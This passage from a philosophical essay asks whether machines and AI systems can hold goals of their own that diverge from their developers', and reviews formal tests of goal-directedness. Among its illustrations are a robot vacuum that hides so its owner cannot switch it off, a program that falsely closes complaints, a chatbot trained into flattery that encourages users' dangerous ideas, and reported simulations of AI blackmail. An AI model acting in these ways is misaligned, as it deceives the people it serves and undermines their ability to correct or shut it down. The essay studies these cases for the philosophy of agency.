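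The American and Canadian governments' final report, published in 2004, assigned responsibility more readily. It found that FirstEnergy had failed to keep trees clear of its lines, and that its operators did not realise how serious the situation was, partly because their alarm software had stopped working. The causes included a tree and a program, but people were responsible for cutting back the tree.

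Cubitt (2010) objects that Bennett leaves out how the public utility and the market affected each other, which he thinks produced the behaviour that caused the collapse. This is unfair, because she describes both the law of 1992 and the lack of profit in reactive power, and she names regulating companies as one way people could intervene. The problem is that she writes about the other parts of the assemblage in the same way. She says that to prevent future blackouts, Congress must find the courage to resist the industry and reactive power "will also have to do its part", although nobody can make demands of reactive power as voters can of Congress.

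### Hayles and machines that interpret

The literary critic N. Katherine Hayles thinks that writers such as Bennett neglect cognition by focusing so much on material forces. In *Unthought* (2017) she defines cognition as a process that interprets information in contexts that connect it with meaning, which does not require consciousness. Most of what goes on in a human brain is cognition without awareness, and she also finds cognition in plants and single-celled organisms.

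For Hayles, interpretation requires a system to select between possible responses. She calls this selection a choice, but doesn't mean that it involves free will. A computer meets the requirement because what it does with a signal depends on other information it has. A hammer doesn't, because it transmits the force of a blow without taking in any information about what it hits. Hayles calls computers and organisms "cognisers" and reserves the word "actor" for them. She calls hammers, landslides and electric currents "agents", although most philosophers would expect "agent" to be the more demanding term.

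Hayles is largely interested in combinations of people and machines that interpret things together, which she calls "cognitive assemblages". One of her examples is the traffic control system in Los Angeles. Sensors in the roads count passing cars, software adjusts the timing of the traffic lights, and human operators intervene when something unusual happens. Unlike Bennett's grid, this system has some parts that interpret and others, such as the asphalt, that don't.

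A hammer can surprise its user by slipping, but a program can also do so by misreading an instruction. Suppose a company tells a program to clear its backlog of complaints, and the program marks them all as closed without answering any. The program has not broken down, and it need not have acquired a goal of its own. It has interpreted "clear" in a way nobody at the company intended, and it may start answering complaints once somebody explains what the word meant.

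However, some of the things Hayles counts as cognisers do not have goals. A spell-checker uses the surrounding words to decide whether a writer meant "there" or "their", which is interpretation in context. But if the writer rejects the correction, the spell-checker does not look for another way to make the change, so it falls well short of pursuing a goal flexibly.

Critics may also doubt that computers interpret anything. Searle would say that the symbols in a spell-checker have meaning only for the people who use it. Hayles uses a less demanding notion of meaning, in which a signal's meaning depends on its context and consequences, and nobody has to understand it. Computers fairly clearly interpret things in this sense, but that conclusion is less exciting than it first appears because it doesn't imply that anything matters to them.

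*Bacteria to AI* (2025) extends the same framework from microbes to language models. Hayles takes cognition to consist of sensing, interpreting, responding, anticipating and learning, and argues that some AI systems have these abilities. She rejects the idea that a language model's output is meaningless until a human reads it. But she has also written of such models' "systemic fragility of reference". They learn how words relate to one another from enormous quantities of text, but lack the bodily experience that connects a word to a thing. A model can, for example, describe the taste of a lemon convincingly without having tasted one.

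Neither point shows whether a language model has goals. A system could interpret text very well without pursuing anything, and one with a poor grasp of what its words refer to might still keep steering users towards the same result.

### Who draws the line, and what it hides

Suchman, an anthropologist who worked for many years at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, accepts most of what Barad says about boundaries. She is interested in who draws them around a "smart" machine, and whose work ends up hidden. This concern comes partly from Donna Haraway, who took the cyborg, a figure associated with the space race and the military, and reclaimed it as an image of how closely people and machines are joined. Haraway had urged anyone who studies these connections to look for the labour that makes them work.

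Machines that seem to act on their own often depend on human labour that is hard to see. Suchman cites Alexandra Chasin, who observed that a smart machine's helpful manner conceals the work of bank staff, programmers and the people who make its chips. Chasin also noted that the number of domestic workers in the United States had risen along with the number of electronic household appliances. In keyhole surgery, surgeons look at a screen instead of directly into the patient's body. Margun Aanestad found that this depends on constant adjustments to the equipment, mostly by nurses, whose work became more important as it became harder to see.

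In Dawn Goodwin's study of anaesthesia, the work of keeping a patient alive shifts gradually from the patient's body to a team of people and machines, and then back. Asking which of them is really keeping the patient alive would miss what the anaesthetist has to manage. But Suchman does not conclude that agency is an illusion. Because boundaries have consequences, she agrees with Barad that "accountability is mandatory", and she wants people to examine what a particular arrangement does, and to whom, instead of looking for a single author.

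Her question is also worth asking before crediting a machine with a goal. A delivery robot that finds its usual pavement blocked might cross the road and reach the customer's door by another route. It seems to be changing its means to achieve the same end. If an operator in another city is steering it, the goal is the operator's. But if nobody is steering, the existence of programmers and chip makers doesn't explain why it crosses the road at that moment. Hidden labour can make a machine appear to have goals when it doesn't, but finding some labour doesn't prove that this has happened.

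The anthropologist Alf Hornborg wants to drop the language of machine agency altogether. In *Artifacts Have Consequences, Not Agency* (2017), he argues that we need to keep the distinction between beings that can feel and things that can't, because without it we cannot see how some people use things to exploit others. He draws on Marx's idea of fetishism, the mistake of treating relations between people as if they were powers of objects. For example, the machines in Britain's cotton mills seemed productive in themselves, but they also depended on cheap cotton that enslaved people grew in America. Someone who credits a machine with agency may overlook the people exploited to produce its output.

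Bennett had answered a similar objection seven years earlier, in the preface to *Vibrant Matter*. She calls the search for human power behind things "demystification", and agrees that a democracy cannot hold officials to account without it. But she argues that it always uncovers something human, so anyone who relies on it alone will miss what things contribute. She adds that exposing greed or hypocrisy does not reliably make people angry, and that their anger does not reliably lead to reform. Even if she is right about this, it does not justify describing greedy people as one influence among many.

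Suchman's work answers Hornborg better, because she uses the vocabulary of distributed agency to identify the labour he fears it will hide. Whether this vocabulary masks power seems to depend on who uses it and for what purpose. FirstEnergy's spokesman blamed the movements of the current, but a manufacturer can also escape blame by insisting that its product is only a tool that the customer misused.

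Hornborg is right that hinges, bridges and electric currents have consequences but no purposes. His argument is weaker as a general rule. If only beings that can feel have purposes, then no insentient machine can have a goal that differs from its maker's, whatever it does, but this follows from his definition, not from evidence about machines. Claiming that a machine has its own goals may mask the power of the people behind it, but that doesn't make the claim false. A company might use the claim to blame its robot for harm, and the robot could still have developed a goal of its own.

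### From divergence in effect to divergence in goal

Bennett's account can express divergence in a machine's effects but not in its goals. If one vacuum cleaner drifts under the sofa because the floor slopes, and a robot vacuum hides there when its bin is full, her vocabulary does not distinguish them, because both have a trajectory and both frustrate the owner.

Pickering can express both, since he has a clear idea of what a goal is and uses it to explain what Glaser did. He would describe each robot as a source of resistance and attribute goals only to the people in the house. But he could drop the assumption that only people have goals and keep the rest of his theory. Barad can say that the second robot and its designers have different aims once a cut has separated them, but has to take the idea of an aim from elsewhere.

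Hayles comes closest, because she can explain why only the second robot is a candidate for having a goal. The first slides on the sloping floor without interpreting anything, while the second responds to the weight of its bin in light of where it is. But we cannot tell from her definition of cognition whether the second robot has an aim or only a clumsy habit, since it would count as a cogniser in either case.

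## Are a machine's goals its own or borrowed from its makers?

Even if the robot vacuum cleaner hides so that its owner can't switch it off, a sceptic can deny that the aim is the robot's own. People built the robot and chose the score it learned to increase, so perhaps its goals are derived from theirs, like the meaning of the sign on the fire door. Verbeek answered by pointing to effects that nobody had planned, but an unplanned effect need not be anyone's aim.

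### Thirsty people and thirsty lawns

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle compares three statements about thirst. When he says that he is thirsty, he reports a desire to drink that he really has, which he calls "intrinsic" intentionality. When he says that his lawn is thirsty, he means only that it lacks water and that he would be thirsty in its place. He calls this "as-if" intentionality, which he does not count as a kind of intentionality. The third statement is that the French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty". The sentence does mean this, but its intentionality is derived from French speakers, who could have used the same words to mean something else.

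The light that comes on when the robot's bin is full has derived intentionality, because engineers decided what it would mean. But nobody decided that the robot should avoid its owner, so it can't have derived that aim from anyone. Searle would have to call the hiding "as-if" intentionality, meaning that the robot has no goal, not even a borrowed one, and only behaves as if it did.

Searle warns that if we give up the distinction between real and as-if intentionality, everything in the universe turns out to have a mind. A dropped stone behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth and were following the law of falling bodies to get there. This is a good objection to anyone who finds goals wherever there is regular behaviour. But a stone that lands on a table doesn't look for a way round it, whereas the robot vacuum goes under the bed when its owner blocks the sofa. We can recognise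 that difference without deciding whether either has a mind. Searle could accept it and still say that the robot lacks the conscious feeling he has when he is thirsty. That is probably true of vacuum cleaners, but something can pursue a goal flexibly without feeling anything.

Searle's "Chinese room" argument of 1980 aims to show that running a program isn't enough for real understanding. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, but the rules tell him which symbols to hand out when other symbols come in. The people outside call these symbols questions and answers, and to them his replies look like a native speaker's. He has done everything a computer running a program would do, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. Some critics replied that he is only one part of a system that does understand. Searle answered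 that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Philosophers have argued about Searle's room ever since, but the argument is about understanding. The rules could also happen to produce notes that persuade the people outside to keep the room open, and different notes whenever someone finds a new reason to close it, without the man inside knowing. Searle would say that nothing in the room wants it to stay open. He may be right, but anyone who tried to close it would meet the same resistance whether he is or not.

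Searle accepts that a machine could have a mind. He thinks that brains are machines, and that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain would have intentionality too. But he claims that running a program is not enough to provide those powers.

### The landmine and the worm

In *Computer systems* (2006), the philosopher Deborah Johnson sets out five conditions that behaviour traditionally has to meet to count as action. The agent must have mental states, including an "intending to act". It must do something outwardly, its internal states must cause what it does, its behaviour must have an effect, and that effect must fall on someone who can be helped or harmed by it. She thinks computers plausibly meet every condition except the one about mental states.

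The intending matters most to Johnson. She imagines that John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary, and that each has a gun within reach, but only John shoots. He does so because he formed an intending to act, which Johnson traces to his freedom. She considers the suggestion that neural networks, whose behaviour their programmers can't fully foresee, might be free in the same way, but answers that we have no way of knowing whether they are. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't support her conclusion that computers can never be moral agents.

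In her view, computers have intentionality because their designers set them up to respond in certain ways. A search engine is ready to return results when somebody types in a few words. The designer built in this readiness, and the user triggers it. Sticks also respond to what people do with them, but they lack intentionality because nobody designed them to respond that way.

Johnson illustrates this with a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. Neither the designers nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and how it worked, so the explosion should not be treated like a rockfall. Her account handles this divergence in effect well because it recognizes the role of the designers and soldiers without implying that they intended the result.

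Johnson's other case is a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and infects them with a worm. The program learns which techniques work best on each kind of machine, until neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it gets in. Johnson thinks the learning changes nothing, because "it learns as it was programmed to learn".

But the worm learns only new ways to infect computers, which is still what its designer wanted. Johnson does not discuss a program that learns a new goal, and her sentence would be just as true of one. When the vacuum cleaner learned to hide, it was also learning as its engineers had programmed it to. That shows they took a risk, as Johnson says of the worm's designer, but not that they aimed to keep the robot away from its owner.

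### A vending machine in Panama

In 1985 Daniel Dennett tried to use a vending machine that accepts a worthless metal disc as an example in a discussion of error with other philosophers. Jerry Fodor immediately replied that the example was irrelevant because artefacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett centred a 1987 essay on the machine.

The machine takes American quarters. When a coin of the right size, weight and material drops in, the machine goes into a state Dennett calls Q and accepts the coin. A good enough fake also puts it into Q. As with the false signal in the radio telescope, accepting the fake is a mistake only because people want the machine to detect real quarters.

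Panama has a coin called the quarter-balboa. American mints struck those issued between 1966 and 1984 from the same metal stock as quarters, and standard vending machines could not tell the two apart. In the United States, a machine that accepts a quarter-balboa has made a mistake. If its owners move it to Panama to sell drinks for quarter-balboas, accepting that coin becomes correct and the American quarter becomes the fake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

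Dennett then asks whether the machine, after ten years of accepting quarters, correctly recognises its first quarter-balboa in Panama or mistakes it for a quarter. His answer depends on how the machine got there. If a drinks company chose it because it accepts quarter-balboas, it recognises them correctly from the first coin. If somebody shipped it there by accident, its state means nothing until people notice that it is useful and start using it. He thinks there is no further fact about what the state really means, so taking the machine apart would not reveal one.

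Fodor and Searle could agree with all of this, since they already believed that an artefact's states mean only what people take them to mean. They disagreed when Dennett extended it to people. Dennett imagines that Jones, who is used to seeing horses, is moved to a planet inhabited by "schmorses", which look like horses but aren't. Jones sees one and has the thought he would usually have on seeing a horse. He might be thinking, mistakenly, that it is a horse, or correctly that it is a schmorse. Dennett's opponents hold that it must be one or the other, but Dennett holds that there is no fact about which interpretation is right if the evidence supports both equally well.

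Dennett imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and must sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. A fixed building might be in the way of a future motorway, so she has a giant robot built to carry the capsule around. The robot must find energy, avoid danger and compete with similar robots without asking her. It therefore works out goals of its own, and some of them may harm her. Another robot might persuade it to give up its mission. Dennett's opponents would say that the robot has only derived intentionality, however well it plans, because she had it built for her own purposes.

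But Richard Dawkins describes living things the same way, as machines that natural selection built to preserve their genes. Dennett argues that if the robot's goals are derived because a design process produced it to serve something else, then human goals are derived too.

The word "derived" has changed its meaning here. French speakers give a sentence its meaning by using it to say something. Genes don't mean or want anything, and Dennett himself stresses that natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing. Searle can therefore reply that evolution caused us to feel thirst, but the thirst is still ours. However, this reply makes it harder to deny that machines have goals of their own. If our goals can be our own although natural selection produced them, then a machine's goals aren't borrowed merely because its makers produced them. Searle's case against machines would then rest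 entirely on his claim that programs lack the causal powers of brains.

The story of the sleeper also shows that a goal can come from somebody and later stop matching what that person wanted. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, yet many couples use contraception. Even if Dennett is right that human goals are derived, these couples are not pursuing what natural selection favoured.

### Is a useful description a true one?

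Dennett's instrumentalist test is whether we can reliably predict a system's behavior by assuming that it acts sensibly on beliefs and goals, which he calls taking the "intentional stance". *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) uses this test to answer critics who say that talk of AI agents is only a convenient fiction. It argues that these systems' agency is probably real if ascribing agency to them captures what they do and describing their low-level algorithms can't.

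An obvious difficulty with the argument is that usefulness depends on who is predicting. An engineer who can't follow billions of calculations may need to say that a program "wants" to win at chess, but her limitations are not a fact about the program. Dennett had answered a similar worry by imagining Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. They could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he places an order, but would miss that he would have placed the same order by letter if his phone had been broken. This is a good answer because the Martians miss a fact about the stockbroker, and the same kind of fact distinguishes the robot from the stone.

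Calling a robot an intentional system doesn't show that it has a mind or that anyone may blame it. Spiegel points out that Dennett thinks every moral agent must be an intentional system but doesn't think every intentional system is a moral agent.

### What a habit is for

Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske looked to a state's history for a fact about what it means that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that supporters of this approach usually take a thing's function to be what natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals with hearts survived, so pumping is the heart's function. A heart that fails still has this function, which is why we can call it defective.

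Histories of this kind also explain how an animal can be wrong. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), natural selection preserved certain perceptual states in toads because those states helped them catch flies. A toad that snaps at a lead pellet instead has made a mistake, even if nobody is watching.

Dretske thought that people had merely assigned the vending machine its function, but he allowed that an artefact could acquire functions of its own by learning. When Dennett told him about the robot with the capsule, Dretske replied that such a machine could not have original intentionality when it was first made but might acquire it as it learned from its surroundings.

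*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) takes up the philosopher Nicholas Shea's later version of the idea, in which learning from feedback can play the same role as natural selection. In Shea's account, an outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped create or reinforce the disposition that produced it.

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. They first train a network to predict what comes next in a text, using a program that adjusts the numbers inside the network, called weights, to reduce its errors. They may then train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes training as a form of artificial selection, in which the function of a set of weights depends on how they helped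 reduce error.

Training can only reinforce what actually earns the reward. If developers want honest answers, but the people comparing answers tend to prefer those that agree with them, the chatbot will develop a disposition to agree with people because agreeing won their approval. On the historical account, the purpose of that disposition is to win approval, even though the developers wanted honesty. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, cites a similar real case, in which a version of ChatGPT learned to respond so positively to its users that it encouraged their dangerous ideas.

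The historical account therefore allows a machine to have a purpose that nobody gave it and that its developers would reject. The machine need not be conscious, just as a toad need not reflect on flies for its states to be about them.

But a behavior can have a function without the animal or machine having that function as a goal. Dennett gives the example of the newly hatched cuckoo, which tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest. This leaves it with fewer rivals for food, but the chick surely doesn't know that. The vacuum cleaner's hiding may be similar. Suppose the habit became established because it stopped the owner from switching the robot off, which gave it more cleaning time. The function of hiding is then to stop her, even if the robot does nothing else to avoid her when she blocks the sofa. To have the goal of staying on, the robot would also have to try other ways to stay on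 when hiding failed, so we need to know what it does now as well as how it was trained.

### But the developer chose the training

Someone who agrees with Johnson will object that the developers chose the data, the reward and the training method, so any resulting purpose is still indirectly theirs.

Choosing a process is different from choosing its result. If a school pays its pupils for every book they finish, some will want the thinnest books in the library. The head teacher chose the scheme, but she doesn't want them to read thin books. An objector may answer that the pupils already liked money and free time, whereas a network had no wishes before training, so everything it pursues comes from its developers. This is a real difference, but it concerns the cause of the goal. The developers may not share the goal or even know about it, so it would be odd to say that the network is pursuing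 it on their behalf.

The objection is more persuasive about responsibility. Developers who keep rewarding flattery can't put all the blame on the chatbot, just as a head teacher who keeps the scheme going after seeing what the pupils borrow can't put it all on the pupils.

A goal can also be a machine's own without diverging from its developers'. A girl may take up the violin because her parents want her to, and then come to love it. Playing is then her own goal as well as theirs. Similarly, if training reinforced honest answers because they were honest, then on the historical account the chatbot would have a function of its own that matched what its developers wanted.

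A more technical doubt about applying the account to AI is whether training counts as selection. In natural selection, individuals compete and some leave more copies of themselves, whereas most training gradually adjusts the weights of a single network. *Learning and Selection* (2008) argues that many kinds of learning are not selection processes, which is a problem for theories that rely on selection to fix functions. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) agrees that it is unclear whether language models undergo the right kind of selection, but notes that on Shea's theory learning alone may be enough to fix functions. Shea's theory seems better for this purpose, because what matters is that past results explain the present disposition, and in training they do.

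Fodor complained that Dretske needed a sharp line between the period when an animal is learning what a state means and the later period when it can get things wrong. Any such line would be arbitrary for an animal, but less so for the many AI systems that developers finish training on a particular day and release with fixed weights. A vacuum cleaner that keeps learning in someone's home is more like an animal in this respect.

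*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) discusses the problem of Davidson's "Swampman", a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being produced by a freak accident. Swampman has no evolutionary history, so on a strictly evolutionary theory its thoughts are about nothing, although it talks and behaves just as a person would. An accidental copy of a trained network raises the same problem. If the copy changed its methods to keep winning users' approval, it would be strange to deny that it had a goal merely because nobody had trained it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) concludes that theories based only on evolutionary history will struggle with systems that have none. Theories that also count learning can cover trained networks, but not accidental copies of them.

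The hardest problem is that training history alone may not settle what a disposition is for. Agreeing with users, pleasing them and getting a high score from the reward model may all have happened together during training, and each helps explain why the disposition became stronger. Dennett would say that if no other evidence favours one of these purposes, there is no fact about which one the disposition has. Millikan and Dretske hoped to avoid that conclusion, but they may not be able to for trained networks.

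### Positions on current AI systems

In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, the computer scientist Rainer Rehak (2025) argues that AI systems are tools. He says that agency implies an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of acting otherwise, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. AI systems, he argues, have their "intentions" set from outside. They behave deterministically, except where developers have added random numbers, and if a system fails to serve its purpose, the manufacturer changes it. He worries that calling AI systems agents diverts attention from the companies and authorities that deploy them.

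His requirements combine several rungs of the ladder of agency, so a system could fail to meet them and still pursue a goal. He is right that randomness isn't agency, but his claim that these systems have no internal representations is doubtful. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes language models that build representations of the state of a game board to work out what to do next. Manufacturers correct their products, but this doesn't show that the products have no goals. People also train dogs to stop chasing cats, which the dogs had wanted to do.

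The philosopher Patrick Butlin thinks the method of training matters. In supervised learning, a network learns from examples with correct answers, such as photographs labelled "cat" or "dog". In reinforcement learning, it acts and receives rewards. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that both kinds of system meet Dretske's criteria for agency, because both learn to respond selectively to what they receive. But he thinks that only those trained by reinforcement learning are agents. The label a network gives a photograph has no effect on which photograph it receives next. A program learning to play chess, however, has to continue from the positions its own moves create, so it learns to make moves that are useful for what they lead to.

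Butlin's distinction explains why a system can do a job well without having a goal. It also suggests that a language model that has only learned to predict text might not be an agent, but might become one if its developers then train it to complete tasks through reinforcement learning.

Butlin (2023) adds that some systems do more than this. If a system uses a model of its surroundings to compare the results of possible actions before choosing one, he thinks it is capable of something we can reasonably call acting for reasons. Davidson would probably object, since he thought that beliefs and desires require language. But such a system has one state that represents how things are and another that ranks outcomes, and together they cause what it does. That is close to Davidson's primary reason if we can call these states a belief and a pro attitude, which Searle denies.

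The philosopher Leonard Dung treats having goals as a matter of degree. A pocket calculator has none, because it doesn't keep trying to reach any particular state, and saying that it wants to get its sums right doesn't help anyone predict what it will do. But we can sometimes understand a chess program better by supposing that it is trying to capture the queen. Dung thinks that many current AI systems have goals in this minimal sense, and that a sufficiently complex language model can have the goal of predicting text accurately, but that a higher degree of goal-directedness requires more than habit.

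*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) calls AI systems agents to the extent that they adapt their behaviour as if they had beliefs and goals, and deliberately avoids the question of whether they have minds. Searle would say that this is the question that matters. But the definition still lets us describe a system whose goals diverge from its developers', and the paper notes that a system trained with a reward may not adopt that reward as its goal. The paper is also more inclined to ascribe agency to a system that pursues the same goals in many different environments than to one that can only play chess.

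*How to Count AIs* makes the strongest claim, that AI agents "already promote goals of their own by making decisions of their own". Its evidence includes the flattering chatbot and simulations in which AI systems with conflicting goals sometimes attempted blackmail. It concludes that the law can't rely only on holding the people behind these systems accountable. Some of this evidence shows only that developers can't fully predict or control what their systems do, which is also true of landmines. The chatbot is a better example, because training rewarded positive responses and so gave it a tendency to flatter that its developers hadn't wanted. But its flattery may still be only a habit, unless the chatbot finds other ways to win people's approval when flattery stops working.

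## How can one test whether a system pursues a goal?

Engineers want a robot to enter whichever of two rooms is lit. During training the lit room happens to always be the left one, and the robot learns to enter it reliably. Its training record is equally consistent with heading for the light and heading for the left-hand room. The flattering chatbot raises the same difficulty, because agreeing with users and pleasing them went together during its training.

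Testing whether a system has a particular goal requires predicting what it would do in new circumstances with that goal and without it. Computer scientists have proposed several ways to do this since 2018. Philosophers had already tried to make claims about agency testable, but not claims about goals.

### Agency at a chosen level

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) sets three conditions for being an agent. A system is interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state, autonomous if it can change its state without a stimulus, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes. Floridi and Sanders add that we can apply these conditions only at a stated "level of abstraction", meaning the set of features an observer has chosen to record. A mechanic and an insurer, for example, will record different features of the same car.

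One of their cases is a spam filter. An observer who records only which messages arrive and which get through will find the filter meets all three conditions, since it reacts to mail, runs without an operator and learns what its user counts as junk. An observer who also reads the code will see fixed rules for sorting messages and learning from corrections, and at that level the filter is neither autonomous nor adaptable.

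One objection is that the choice of level decides the answer. Floridi has replied that levels can be compared, because some give models that are more informative or fit the data better. That rules out poor levels, but both views of the spam filter are accurate. Which is more informative depends on whether you are using or repairing it.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the method of levels to argue against its inventors. If a program follows a table that nothing can modify, an observer who can see the table will conclude that the program is not a moral agent and that its designer remains responsible for it. This is reasonable for a fixed table, but seeing a system's mechanism isn't enough in general to disqualify it as a moral agent. People would still be adaptable if neuroscientists wrote down the rules by which brains learn.

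Floridi and Sanders treat morality as a threshold on what an observer can record. They call an agent good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. Users of a spam filter, for example, could limit how many genuine emails it may block and check its record without asking what it intended.

None of the three conditions involves a goal. A river rises when it rains, wears away its banks even in dry weather, and sometimes cuts a new channel that changes how it will respond to the next storm. At a level that records only rainfall, water height and the river's course, it seems to be interactive, autonomous and adaptable, but it isn't pursuing a goal. We therefore can't use the conditions to determine what the wheeled device is heading for.

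### Two explanations compete

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's intentional stance into a comparison of two hypotheses about a system. The first is that the system is a "device" that follows a rule linking what it senses to what it does. The second is that it is an "agent" that picks whatever actions best serve some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. Each hypothesis assigns a probability to every move the system makes. Both are treated as equally likely at the start, and Bayes' rule then shifts belief towards the one that gave the actual moves a higher probability.

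In the paper's informal examples, a falling stone is a device, because Newton's laws explain its curved path and saying that it wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is on the borderline, since "start heating if it's too cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. For the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves, a mechanical description takes a vast list of numbers that look arbitrary, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal.

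One test of the method used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and to whatever was in front of it, which still allows about 100 trillion different rules. An agent could have any one of the balloons as its goal. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the method favoured the device by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the method favoured the agent by roughly 900 to one. The method still classified the triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 it needed, because a device would have been very unlikely to get there.

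The result depends on which hypotheses are compared. One triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device hypothesis predicted this path better if an agent had to keep the same goal throughout, but the agent hypothesis did much better once agents could change goals. Another triangle followed the walls, and Orseau and colleagues report that it no longer looked like an agent once they described it with a simple rule for turning. But balloons were the only goals they had allowed. They didn't include the hypothesis that the triangle wanted to avoid walls, so the result doesn't show that the turning rule would have predicted the path better than that hypothesis.

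The wheeled device is as hard to classify as the thermostat. "It turns left" and "it wants to be in the left-hand room" are about equally short, and they predict the same behaviour as long as turning left leads to the left-hand room.

### Changing what actions do

One way to separate these descriptions is to break the link between the turn and the room. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. They contrast a profit-maximising company, which would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe but would not adapt if the pipe were wider. They argue that a test based only on what a system actually does could mistake the rock for an agent.

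The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is usually on the right, so the mouse steps right, although the floor is icy and the mouse slides the other way one time in four. Experimenters can change these conditions, let the mouse learn about the change over many trials, and see whether it adapts. If they usually put the cheese on the left, a mouse that is pursuing cheese will start stepping left. If they still usually put the cheese on the right but make the ice so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way three times in four, it should also step left, because that is now the best way to end up on the right. A mouse that steps right only out of habit would keep doing so in both cases.

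Kenton and colleagues propose this kind of adjustment as a test to distinguish goal-directed influence from incidental side effects, such as the vacuum cleaner waking the baby. The test is strict enough to exclude a thermostat on its own. If an engineer rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. The thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. The same is true of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Once developers have frozen such a system's learned behaviour, it can't adapt to a change in what its actions do, but the training process would have produced different behaviour in a different environment.

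If the lit room had been on the right during training, the same process would have produced a wheeled device that goes right. On this definition, the training is therefore directed at the light, as the engineers wanted, but the frozen device isn't directed at anything. When the device goes left even though the light is on the right, it diverges from the engineers' intention in effect but not in goal. This conclusion may appeal to anyone who thinks that machines borrow their goals from their makers.

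Some systems with frozen weights can still adapt when the effects of their actions change. If someone tells a language model in one sentence that the button marked "save" now deletes the file, the model may well stop pressing it. A similar test could work for the flattering chatbot. If its developers tell it that a certain user gives low marks to praise, and it switches to the blunt criticism that this user enjoys, its flattery was probably more than a habit.

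### Putting a number on a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for how strongly a system's behaviour points to one goal rather than another, which a yes-or-no test can't show. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better than chance we can predict the system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a given goal.

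The first step is to turn a goal into predictions. A goal here is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. For a system that makes a single choice, the prediction is

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\, u(d,s)}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\, u(d',s)}}$$

where $d$ is an option, $s$ is what the system observes, and $u(d,s)$ is the utility we can expect if it takes that option. The sum in the denominator runs over all the options, so that the probabilities add up to one. The number $\beta$ is the weight on the goal. If it is zero, the formula predicts a random choice, and the larger it is, the more strongly the formula predicts the best option. Allowing every value of $\beta$ means that the measure can recognise a clumsy pursuer of a goal as well as a perfect one. Among all the patterns of choice that do equally well by the goal, the formula picks the most random, so it assumes nothing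 about the system beyond the goal and how well it does.

The score is then

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\ln \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \ln \frac{1}{n}\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the system's actual behaviour, $n$ is the number of options, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is an average over the choices the system really makes. The first logarithm is high when the goal made those choices likely, and the second is what a random guess would have earned. The maximum means that we use whichever $\beta$ predicts best. If there are several decisions, we add up the terms. The unit is the nat, which is what natural logarithms give.

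In one example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right with equal probability and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting prediction scores −0.50 on average and a random guess scores −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, or ln 2, the maximum for one choice between two options. Doubling all the utilities does not change the score, and a system can't score above zero for an outcome it cannot affect.

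The score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. MacDermott and colleagues simulated a small world where an agent must reach a corner without being blown over a cliff. As they enlarged the target from one square to four, the score fell even for an agent that acted perfectly, because doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying.

### The two rooms again

Suppose the engineers now test the wheeled device with the light on the right, and it goes left in nine of ten trials. A device that chose at random would go left that often in only about one in a hundred sets of ten trials.

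For the goal "be in the left-hand room", the best-fitting weight gives left a probability of 0.9. The average log-probability is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1, or about −0.325. Subtracting the log-probability of a random guess, −ln 2, gives the device a score of about 0.37.

On the published definition, the goal "be in the lit room" also scores 0.37. The definition allows $\beta$ to be negative, which turns a goal into its opposite, and a device that avoids the light nine times in ten is as predictable as one that seeks the left nine times in ten. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that anyone who dislikes it can make the score negative when behaviour does worse than chance, which would give −0.37 here. If we instead forbid negative values of $\beta$, the best choice is $\beta = 0$ and the score is 0.

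The engineers can remove the problem by switching the light between the rooms at random. If the device still goes left nine times in ten, it ends up in the lit room half the time, so assuming that it seeks or avoids the light doesn't help predict which room it will enter.

| Goal | Training, light always left | Test, light always right | Light at random |
|---|---|---|---|
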